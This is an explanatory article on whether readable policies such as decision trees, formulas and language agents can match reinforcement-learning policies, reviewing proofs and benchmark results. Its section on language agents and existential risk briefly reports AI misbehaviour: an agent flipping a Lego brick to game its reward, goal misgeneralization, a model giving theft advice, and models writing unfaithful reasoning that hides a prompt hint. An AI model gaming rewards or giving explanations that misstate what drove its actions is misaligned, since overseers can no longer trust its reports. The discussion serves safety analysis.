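# Can explainable policies match reinforcement learning in robotics and agent tasks?

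## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, turns what it observes into an action. Many of the strongest policies in robotics and game playing are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which uses trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Such a network can hold millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it produced one action and not another. Researchers have proposed decision trees, formulas, programs, and agents that write out their reasons as explainable alternatives. Whether these can do the same tasks as well has to be tested, and the question is easily muddled because "explainable" has several meanings and people tend to use "reinforcement learning" to mean anything opaque.

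### Policies and how machines learn them

When a two-armed robot folds a towel, the state is the full situation at one moment, meaning the position of the arms and of every part of the cloth. The observation is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors detect. It covers only part of the state, since one corner of the towel may be hidden under the rest. An action is a small movement of the arms or grippers, and the robot makes many of them each second. A policy is a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A robot that sees only part of the state has to use its observations in place of s.

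A reward is a number that the designers assign to each step, for instance 1 when the towel lies neatly in quarters and 0 at every step before. The return adds up the rewards of a whole attempt, usually with a discount γ slightly below 1, so that G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . With γ = 0.99, a robot that finishes the fold at step 200 earns a return of about 0.13, while one that finishes at step 300 earns about 0.05. The discount therefore favors faster folding, even without an explicit rule about speed.

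Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The robot repeatedly attempts the task and mostly fails, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded a higher return more likely. This requires a great many attempts and a reward that measures the right thing, but no human demonstrations.

Imitation learning starts from recordings instead. A person steers the arms through a few hundred folds while the robot logs each observation and the action taken. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, trains the policy to make the recorded actions probable. It maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs, which doesn't measure whether the towel ends up folded.

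A language-conditioned policy, π(a | s, ℓ), also takes an instruction in words, ℓ, as input, so the same policy can fold a towel in thirds or hang it on the rail depending on the instruction. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies of this kind, neural networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations. Nothing in this setup requires the network to output a reason for its movements.

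### What "explainable" can mean

Surveys usually divide explanations by when they arise. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining RL agents, likewise separates agents that are interpretable by design from explanations that a separate method produces after training. That division is too coarse for comparing robots and software agents, so it helps to distinguish four senses of "explainable".

The strictest kind of explainable policy is a rule that a person can follow from input to action. For the towel, the rule might be a small decision tree: if the two near corners are more than two centimetres apart, move the left gripper towards the right one; otherwise, let go. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), called this property simulatability, meaning that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation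 that produces the output.

Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A decision tree twenty questions deep can have over a million leaves, yet any single decision takes only twenty comparisons, so a person could follow one action without understanding the whole policy. Lipton suggested that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed to produce a single output. He also concluded that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

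No standard test of simulatability exists. According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), one earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from the actual output of a linear model. The paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what a formula would produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead limits the depth of its decision trees. A policy can therefore be called readable because it meets a size limit that researchers chose, even if no one has tried to read it.

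A policy that a human can simulate may still perform above human level, because following a rule is much easier than finding it or carrying it out in time. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an online essay, argues that such a model must be at human level or below, since otherwise the human could not go through its steps. If that were true, it would settle the comparison in advance. But a person with pencil and paper can work through a short formula for balancing a pole, and a motor that applies the same formula hundreds of times a second may steady a pole that moves too quickly to balance by hand.

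A program that people can inspect before it runs is explainable in a looser sense. A language model might write ten lines for the towel: find the corners, grasp the two nearest, lift, move, release. The reader can see the order of the steps and object to one before the arm moves. But each step calls a ready-made function, and the one that finds the corners may be a neural network. Lipton's second notion, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A program can meet that standard in every line it contains and still rely on a function that fails it when processing the camera image. A decision tree that uses corner positions has the same weakness, because something else has to compute those positions.

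Another kind of explanation is reasoning stated in words, the text that a model writes before or while it acts. "The left corner lies under the cloth, so I will spread the towel first" is easy to understand, but it may have nothing to do with what the arm does next. An explanation is faithful when it reports what produced the action, so that changing its content changes the action. If someone edits the sentence to say that the *right* corner lies under the cloth and the arm makes exactly the same movement, the sentence did not cause the movement. Researchers have since run similar tests on robots. Lipton described an early case of the problem, a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned to act by RL while another learned to turn the first model's internal state into verbal explanations. The second model was trained on what human players had said about their own play, and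 its explanations could sound plausible without describing the agent's decisions.

The last approach is to analyze a network after it has been trained. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced an output, and a counterfactual method identifies what would have had to differ for the robot to grasp elsewhere. The great attraction of these methods is that they leave the policy alone, without reducing its performance. But their explanations tend to be local, applying only to a particular input. Lipton warned that changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, so a map for one frame of the towel video is poor evidence about the next.

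### How a policy learned and whether anyone can read it

Reinforcement learning is a way of training. Explainability is a property of what comes out. All four combinations occur:

| | Trained by RL | Not trained by RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A shallow decision tree whose questions and actions an RL algorithm tuned for reward | A short folding rule that an engineer wrote by hand, or a small tree trained to copy another policy |
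| **Opaque** | A deep network that learned to fold by trial and error | A VLA that learned to fold from human demonstrations |

People forget the lower right cell. Replacing RL with imitation changes the source of the training signal, but the network still has just as many parameters that people can't interpret. Giving the robot an instruction in English doesn't make the network explainable either, since an observer can learn from it what the robot should be doing but not how the network arrived at a movement.

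There is published research on both readable cells. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that learn a single interpretable policy directly from methods that train an interpretable surrogate to imitate an opaque agent. While the network controls the arms, a surrogate such as the small tree is an after-the-fact explanation, and it can be wrong about the network. Once engineers let the tree control the arms, it is the policy, and reading it shows what the robot will do. If the tree was trained to imitate an RL-trained network, its skill may still come indirectly from RL, and a fair account of the result has to credit both the tree and RL.

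One of Lipton's notions, algorithmic transparency, does concern the learning procedure itself, for example whether we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Linear models have this property, but deep networks lack it whether they learn from rewards or from demonstrations, so algorithmic transparency is no reason to prefer imitation learning to reinforcement learning.

### Why the answer matters

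Explanations can matter even for a reliable robot. Lipton argued that tests often fail to capture what people want, or take place under conditions that later change. He granted that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model does not need to be interpretable. As an example of how tests fall short, he cited a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. A doctor reading the rule might well have caught this mistake, which high accuracy on past patients would not have exposed.

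The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a larger claim about safety in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They argue that building language agents would reduce the risk of humans losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a language agent, a program repeatedly calls a large language model and stores the agent's beliefs, goals, plans and observations in files as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town by Park and colleagues in which each resident has a written backstory, records its observations in a text memory, and uses the language model to plan each day. They argue that this design eases three problems.

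Reward misspecification means writing a reward that doesn't match the goal. Popov and colleagues wanted an RL agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Similarly, a towel-folding robot rewarded for a small outline on the table could earn the reward by crumpling the cloth. A language agent would instead receive the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and its language model encodes enough common sense to distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

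Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys, in surroundings with many chests and few keys. When moved to a place with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue, plausibly, that a language agent can avoid this problem because someone can tell it that keys are for opening chests. But they also mention evidence that language models misgeneralize too. InstructGPT, trained to answer harmless questions helpfully, also gave helpful advice on how to steal.

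They claim that language agents are interpretable because anyone can open the agent's files and see what it is trying to do. They contrast this with Gato, a general-purpose network for text, vision and games, whose actions are hard to explain. But they say Gato learned by optimising a loss function, which they treat as the mark of supervised learning, so the example is evidence against opaque networks in general, not RL in particular. They also thought it would be much less safe for descendants of Gato to handle physical objects without specifying their plans in natural language. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that is trained by imitation and outputs only motor commands is close to what they describe. The case for language agents therefore doesn't apply to a policy just because it accepts instructions in English.

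Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimated how much this would improve safety. They started from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% chance of catastrophe, given AGI, and lowered three of the four probabilities behind it. Their stronger set of reductions gives about 0.05%, and their more modest set about 1.9%. The risk therefore falls by a factor of about 200 or about five, depending on what "very substantially" means, and no experiment establishes either figure. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* also predicts a large safety benefit from legible interfaces, but its author was ambivalent about speeding up the development of such agents, since that could leave less time to react to risks.

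The argument depends on the stored text actually driving the agent. In the forum discussion, one reader imagined a task list that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it when it is read, so that the file is in perfect English but means the opposite of what it says. The two philosophers answered that anyone who knows the agent's design could still translate the file. That answer works for a program with a known trick in it, but less well for the language model inside the agent, which they admitted is as uninterpretable as the neurons beneath human reasons. They knew of a study by Turpin and colleagues in which models wrote reasoning to support an answer the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. They replied that agents would not receive biased prompts and that GPT-4 did not repeat the error when they tried it, which is weak evidence for a claim about language agents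 in general. They also assumed that the language model is unaware that its outputs steer an agent. That assumption is harder to defend now that developers train the leading models themselves with RL, as *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* noted of OpenAI's o1.

Even if all of this held, language agents would have to be good enough for people to use them. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini asked how well such agents would plan compared with humans and other kinds of AI. A human strategist draws on everything in the brain, including much that is never put into words, while a language agent would have only its written beliefs and desires. The reader also asked what happens when the world changes and the language model lacks a concept it needs. Waiting for humans to invent the concept, write about it and retrain the model seemed too slow to compete.

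Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents were already more capable than rival designs, citing Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and they expected customers to prefer systems that explain themselves. Yet they conceded that investment will go to RL if RL agents do better, and that language agents may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation. Towel folding is such a task, because it is difficult to put into words how hard to pinch the cloth and when to let go. They suggested an agent that plans in words and uses modules trained by RL for narrow skills. A person could then read the plan for folding the towel but not the policy that moves the fingers.

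## Must a policy that people can read perform worse?

Anyone who insists on a readable policy has fewer policies to choose from. Write Π for the set of all policies, Π_R for the readable ones, and J(π) for the expected return of policy π. Then

max J(π) over Π_R ≤ max J(π) over Π.

The best readable policy cannot beat the best policy overall, but it ties whenever Π_R, the set of readable policies, contains an optimal policy. Many tasks have several optimal policies, and only one of them has to be readable for a tie. The inequality also compares the best possible policies, while engineers compare the policies they get from training. Deep networks also fall short of their best after training, so a good decision tree can beat a badly trained network.

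### Three ways to lose reward

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses a task small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts in a random cell of a two-by-two grid and moves up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Each step in the bottom-right cell, the goal, earns a reward of 1, and steps elsewhere earn nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that starts at the goal and stays there collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and each step an agent takes to reach the goal multiplies that total by 0.99. The coordinate x is below 1 in the left column and above 1 in the right.

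| Starting cell | Always go right | If x ≤ 1 go right, else go down |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom right (goal) | 100 | 100 |
| Bottom left | 99 | 99 |
| Top right | 0 | 99 |
| Top left | 0 | 98.01 |
| **Average** | **49.75** | **99.00** |

An agent that always moves right gets stuck against the wall in the top row. Adding the tree's single test doubles the return. The tree takes a shortest route from every cell, so no policy can do better.

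A readable policy can get less reward here because its class contains no good policy, which we can call an expression gap. Decision trees with no questions can only repeat one move, and the best of them gets a reward of 49.75. Allowing one question eliminates this gap.

There may also be an input gap if the readable inputs leave out something the task needs. Suppose the agent knows neither coordinate. A fixed move still earns at most 49.75, however complicated the rule behind it. An agent with a memory could go right once and then always down, which averages 98.8, and one that flips a coin between right and down at every step averages about 98. Hiding only y does not lower the score, since the tree never uses it.

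This reflects a general result. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) restates that an agent that sees the full state always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. When the agent sees only part of the state, policies without memory may be worse than those with it. According to *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016), memoryless policies may perform poorly if they are deterministic, but randomised ones come close to the optimum in many domains. A tree that receives only the positions of the towel's corners can't respond to a wrinkle in the middle, and adding more questions about the corners won't help.

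Finally, there may be a search gap, where training fails to find the good policy that the class contains. A learner that settles on "always go right" when the one-question tree was available loses 49.25 because of this gap alone.

The gaps add up. Let π* be the best policy of all, π_in the best that uses only the readable inputs, π_R the best readable policy on those inputs, and π̂ the one that training found. Then

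J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_in)] + [J(π_in) − J(π_R)] + [J(π_R) − J(π̂)],

where the brackets are the input gap, the expression gap and the search gap. None of them can be negative, but any of them can be zero. A low score for a tree doesn't reveal which bracket is responsible, and the remedies differ: better inputs, a richer class, or a better training method.

### When many models are equally good

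The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that the expression gap is close to zero for a large family of problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data are structured and the features have a natural meaning, she wrote, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. In one of her examples, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

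She also described a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did, because it helped the researchers find errors in the data and build better features. An engineer who can see why a robot's rule fails might benefit in the same way, although this evidence comes from prediction problems.

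In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains why simple models do so well. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". Suppose the set of these good models is large enough to contain a complicated model and every model within some distance of it. If simple models can approximate complicated ones to within that distance, then the set also contains at least one simple model, which fits the data about as well as the others.

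Noise makes the set large. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models tend to fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. This pushes the analyst towards a simpler class of models, in which a larger share score about the same.

The argument therefore depends on noisy outcomes and a simple class of models that approximates the complex one well. Rudin says the effect may be weaker without noise, as in computer vision, where the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". Complex neural networks dominate such problems. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which defends the same theory, also allows exceptions where nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable model.

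This argument gives little reason to expect a readable solution for much of a robot's work, including vision problems such as turning a camera image of a towel into the positions of its corners. A readable solution seems more likely for choosing a movement once the positions are known, because cloth slips unpredictably and there are many good ways to fold it.

A policy that is close to a good one may still perform very badly, because its errors can compound. A model that predicts arrests slightly differently from a good one makes slightly different errors, and an error in one case doesn't affect the next. But a gripper that closes slightly too early can drop the object, and then every later action starts from a situation the good policy would never have reached. Showing that a policy is close to a good one is therefore not enough to show that it performs well.

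*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports policies that behave identically but represent the task differently internally. It also reports that ensembles of these policies can outperform single policies when conditions change. However, it doesn't establish that any of these policies is simple enough for people to read.

### A proof for mazes

In one kind of maze, a decision tree can perform as well as any other policy. The maze is a grid with d dimensions and k box-shaped obstacles whose sides are parallel to the axes. The agent moves one unit along one axis at a time and aims to reach the goal in the fewest moves. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that some optimal policy is a decision tree whose depth grows no faster than log k + 2^d. Each question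 in the tree compares a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates with a threshold.

The proof relies on there being many shortest routes. In two dimensions, it goes as follows:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole plane, and draw two more lines through the goal. The points where lines cross are the "corners", and there are on the order of k² of them.
2. The lines divide the plane into rectangles. Each rectangle lies wholly inside an obstacle or wholly outside all of them, so an agent in a free rectangle can reach any of its four corners without a detour.
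3. Any shortest route can be bent, at no extra cost, until it leaves the rectangle at a corner and then runs from corner to corner. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can therefore solve the whole maze by looking only at the corners.
4. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by binary search, halving the list of vertical lines with each question and then the list of horizontal ones. It then compares the four corners, adding the distance to each corner to that corner's known distance from the goal, and picks the smallest sum.

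With 100 obstacles, there are 201 lines in each direction. The agent needs about eight questions for each coordinate and three more to choose a corner, or roughly 19 in all. But the lines create about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree has a separate branch for each. Mansour and colleagues limit only the tree's depth, so a person could easily trace a single decision but not the whole policy. A reader also has to trust or recompute the distances stored in the tree, which come from the shortest-path algorithm.

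These results apply to some robots better than others. Mansour and colleagues mention warehouse vehicles and factory assembly. A vehicle moving slowly between rectangular shelves fits the assumptions fairly well. An arm with seven joints fits them much less well. The last stage could involve comparing 2⁷ = 128 corners, or 16,384 for two such arms together, and obstacles that are boxes in a room are usually not boxes when described by joint angles. The model also leaves out momentum, and the only noise it allows is a fixed chance that a move fails and the agent stays where it is. The theorem doesn't cover cloth that slides sideways or any task for which nobody can supply a map.

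The authors leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of noise or beyond mazes. They also point out that there may be undiscovered, high-quality readable policies for Go, chess and Atari games. This is possible, but a proof about mazes is little evidence for it.

### Why training can miss a good tree

Mansour and colleagues built their tree from a known map, so they did not have to learn it. Learning a tree adds the search gap, because the algorithm may not find the best one. Rudin makes a similar distinction for prediction. Breiman gave decision trees a B for accuracy, but he was grading CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses questions by rules of thumb. CART may miss a better tree that modern methods can often find in seconds or minutes.

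This search is harder for policies, and Kohler and colleagues identify a reason. They examined a method by Topin and colleagues (2021) for learning a tree directly by RL, without copying a network. The agent has a real position and a record of bounds on that position. In the four-cell grid, the bounds start at their full width, with x and y each between 0 and 2. The agent can either make an ordinary move or take an information-gathering action, which asks a question such as "is x ≤ 1?". The question leaves the agent in place but narrows the bounds, so an agent in the left column now has x between 0 and 1. After every ordinary move, the bounds return to their full width.

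A designer chooses the reward ζ (zeta) for each question. A low ζ favors small trees, because questions then bring less reward than moves. To extract the tree, a program starts with the full bounds and looks up the policy's action. If the action is a question, the program adds a branching point and repeats the procedure for both answers. If it is a move, the program adds a leaf.

This works only if the policy chooses by the bounds alone. An agent that could see its real position would never need to ask anything. The training method therefore has to hide the position from the policy, which turns an easy, fully observable task into a partially observable one. The policy must also be deterministic and have no memory, or the result would not be an ordinary tree. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows exactly how the task works, so nobody has an efficient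 method for all cases.

In the grid's top-right cell, the best action is to go down at once, but in the top-left cell, going down repeatedly leaves the agent stuck in the corner below. Before any question is asked, the bounds are the same in both cells, so the policy has to treat them alike. Standard RL algorithms estimate how good each action is by averaging over the cells where the agent might be, and the weights in that average change whenever the policy changes elsewhere.

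Questions now also take time, and this delay penalizes asking them. If ζ = 0, the one-question tree earns only 48.8, slightly less than the 49.75 for always going right, so the designer has to reward questions to make the tree worthwhile. At ζ = 0.5, the tree earns 73.9 and is the best deterministic policy available, while always going right still earns 49.75. A coin flip between right and down earns more than either, about 98, but it isn't a tree that people could read as a fixed rule.

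Kohler and colleagues first tried 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, with 100 training runs for each. They tested three standard RL algorithms, along with "asymmetric" versions that use the hidden position during training but not afterwards. The most common result was a tree with no questions. At ζ = 0.5, standard Q-learning produced such a tree in almost every run. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and of a related algorithm, Sarsa, found the right tree more often, but not at a high rate.

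They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried hundreds of training settings, running each ten times for a million steps. Q-learning found the optimal tree in 3% of runs, and an optimal policy in 50% when it could see the position. These rates average over good and bad settings. With the best settings, both asymmetric algorithms succeeded in all ten runs. The evidence shows that direct training is fragile and takes a lot of computation even for a problem with four cells, but it doesn't quite support the paper's statement that RL "consistently fails".

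A further experiment suggests that hidden information was the cause. In a classification task, the label that the agent gives to one example doesn't affect which example comes next. The bounds then contain all the information the agent needs to choose well, so the problem is fully observable, as *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) had already found for supervised learning. On a classification task with four data points, the same standard algorithms reliably learned the best tree. This also suggests why success with trees in medicine or criminal justice may not carry over to control, where each action affects what the agent faces next.

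The obvious way around the problem is to train a network first and copy it into a tree. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the better of two direct methods scored 12 out of 200 with the tree it produced most often, while a typical copied tree scored 185. Kohler and colleagues therefore recommend copying, or training trees whose shape is fixed in advance. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures how well copied policies do on harder benchmarks.

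Copying has its own weakness, because some experts are harder to copy than others that earn the same return. In the grid, any move at the goal earns 1, so an expert that moves left there is just as good as one that moves down. But the expert that moves left uses three different moves, and a tree with one question has only two leaves, so it can't reproduce all three. If the tree chooses "left" for the whole right-hand column, an agent in the top row goes back and forth forever. The copying algorithm VIPER almost always produced the optimal tree when the expert chose at random among equally good moves, but its trees were much worse when the expert broke ties in a fixed order.

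### A trade-off inside neural networks

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured a related trade-off using only neural networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of a network to another, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task. The remaining part is called a circuit, and having fewer connections should make it easier to understand.

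The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The prediction was correct, which is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible description would be.

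For a model with a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance by using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights, which also made the circuits smaller. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

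Circuit size is also only an indirect measure of how understandable a circuit is. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Later evidence depends less on hand-picked tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

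All of these are small language models that predict the next piece of text rather than control robots, so we can't infer from their results how much reward a sparse policy would lose. The extra computation might easily be manageable for a small network that balances a pole, but even a hundredfold increase would be a serious obstacle for a VLA that controls a robot in real time.

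## How close do trees, formulas and short programs come to deep reinforcement learning?

On simulated tasks with only a few inputs, such as balancing a pole on a cart, small trees and short formulas often score as well as networks trained by RL. On simulated walking robots, plain trees usually score much lower, and in video games they need to be given the positions of the objects on the screen. Many of these policies are trained to copy a network, so their scores depend partly on how well they copy it.

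### Copying a network into a tree

Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, the standard copying method, in 2018. Behaviour cloning would fit a tree to a recording of the network, but the recording has no examples from the states that the tree's own mistakes lead to. VIPER collects those too. As *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* sets it out, the method goes like this:

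1. Train a network by RL until it performs well. It has to estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the network's policy from then on.
2. Run the network and record the states it reaches and the action it takes in each.
3. Give each state the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return that the network expects from s and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake.
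4. Fit a decision tree to the weighted examples.
5. Let the tree control the system and record the states that *it* reaches. Label each one with the action that the network would have taken.
6. Add these examples to the old ones, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 5.

If the pole is nearly upright and the expected return is 100 for pushing left and 99 for pushing right, the weight is 1 because the choice makes little difference. If the pole is about to fall and the returns are 100 and 20, the weight is 80. A small tree can't choose the best action in every state, and the weights shift its errors towards states where they do little harm.

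Letting the tree act during training makes a large difference. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control* tested trees on keeping a simulated car in its lane. A copied tree with 256 leaves scored −359. A tree with only 16 leaves scored 395 when trained with DAgger, which is the same loop without the weights.

The evidence that weighting helps is weaker. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that weighted and unweighted copies performed about equally well on average. On the Atari version of Pong, they could not reproduce the finding by Bastani's group that weighting gives smaller trees.

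A copy also inherits the network's failures. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q, to cross a three-dimensional grid in which some cells are likely to destroy the agent. It scored 0, and so did the tree that VIPER copied from it. A network trained with PPO, an RL algorithm that adjusts the policy itself, scored 53.2, and a tree trained without copying a network scored 49.3.

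### Training a tree on reward

Vos and Verwer trained that tree with their method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO). It starts with a single leaf that gives every action equal probability. The tree acts for 10,000 steps, while a separate network estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The algorithm raises the probabilities of the better actions, fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities, and keeps it if it improves the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, the algorithm selects the best tree, fixes each leaf to its most probable action, and discards the network.

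This avoids the hidden-information problem that made direct training fail in the four-cell grid, because the agent doesn't build the tree through its own actions. The table gives average scores over three training runs for some of the 17 tasks, with trees of at most 16 leaves.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (CartPole) | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
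| Swing the pole up, then balance it | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Hold a pendulum upright | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Catch a fleeing antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

A tree got the highest score on four of the 17 tasks, but none of these leads is larger than about one standard error, so they are better evidence of a tie than of a win.

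The number of leaves needed varies a lot between tasks. Taking the best of six runs, Vos and Verwer got close to the best possible score with four leaves on CartPole, 16 on the pendulum and 64 to 128 for swinging the pole up. The four-leaf tree is easy to follow: if the pole leans left and is turning left, the cart moves left, and likewise on the right. They also printed a swing-up tree limited to 32 leaves. Its outer branches mirror each other and bring the cart back towards the middle of the screen. They did not analyze the middle part, which does the balancing, and conceded that the whole tree may be too large to interpret.

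A tree with a fixed action at each leaf is awkward for tasks such as steering, where the best action changes gradually. Paleja and colleagues therefore put a short linear formula in each leaf. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) also learn directly from reward, which is difficult because moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the tree's actions unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to move it. Earlier methods softened each yes-or-no test during training, so that a decision went partly down both branches, and made the tests strict at the end. Making them strict can ruin the policy. On balancing an inverted pendulum, one softened tree scored the maximum of 1,000, but its strict version scored 5. An ICCT always acts on strict tests, even in training, and the algorithm treats them as soft only when calculating how to change them.

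In a simulated spacecraft landing task, an ICCT scored 190 when each formula could use one input, 258 with two, and 301 with all of them. The largest network, with about 69,000 parameters, scored 299. The trees matched the network only when their formulas could use every input, which made the formulas harder to read.

Paleja and colleagues also claim a lead of up to 33% over networks in simulated driving. On a multi-lane ring road, their best readable tree scored 1,281. The 33% figure fits a comparison of that score with the average of three networks, one of which scored only 646. The best network scored 1,240, so the tree's lead over it is about 3%.

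### Forty thousand copied policies

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* covers far more policies than any of these studies. It uses trained networks from a public library for 16 simulated tasks and builds about 40,000 simpler policies that imitate them. Roughly 35,000 are for eight classic control tasks such as CartPole, 5,000 for four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for four Atari games. The simpler policies are linear formulas, ordinary trees, "oblique" trees whose tests can combine several inputs, and very small neural networks.

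There were too many policies for human readers to assess, so the researchers used two measures instead. They timed how long a policy takes to choose one action, to approximate the work of stepping through one decision, and counted the bytes it occupies, to approximate the work of reading all of it. Software libraries distort both measures, because a single short command can hide thousands of calculations. Large and small trees looked almost equally simple until the researchers "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that does one operation at a time. They ran the unfolded programs on identical processors.

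Which class is simplest depends on which of the two measures is used. Trees choose an action faster than small networks because each decision follows only one branch, but a small network can take up fewer bytes than a tree, which fits Lipton's point about deep trees and compact networks.

On classic control, the copies almost always matched the original networks. On the MuJoCo robots and Atari games, the average copy performed worse than the original, even with the best copying method. The policy class with the best balance of reward and simplicity varied by task. It was a small network on the spacecraft landing task and a tree on Pong, where the state consists of 20 numbers. Only policies below a certain complexity solved Pong, perhaps because simpler policies are less able to pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

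The number of inputs mattered most in predicting how simple a task's good policies would be. In the model the researchers trained, it had about 81% of the weight for decision time and 36% for size. Some relatively readable policies solved HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot with 17 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The small neural networks also failed at Seaquest, so the failure isn't specific to trees.

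### Reading two policies for the same hill

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* prints one of its linear policies in full. It is for MountainCar, where a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it can climb the hill on the right. The policy calculates a score for each action from the car's position x and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the scores are:

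| Action | Formula | v = +0.01 | v = −0.005 | v = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 | −0.218 | 0.245 | **0.399** |
| Don't push | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630 | −0.302 | −0.640 | −0.753 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 | **0.518** | **0.394** | 0.353 |

The car pushes right when rolling right at 0.01 and left when rolling left at 0.01. Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy, as it does with a swing. The middle case doesn't fit this pattern, because the car pushes right while rolling slowly left.

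Setting the scores for left and right equal shows why. Pushing right beats pushing left whenever v is above 0.0443x + 0.0133, which is about −0.009 at x = −0.5. The threshold is lower further left, so at x = −1 the car pushes right unless it is rolling left faster than about 0.031. The formulas also show that at x = 0.3, on the way up to the goal, the car stops pushing once its speed exceeds about 0.036, which a few test runs might not reveal. An engineer could ask whether that is intended. Working this out takes a few minutes with a calculator, which would not be enough for a network with thousands of parameters.

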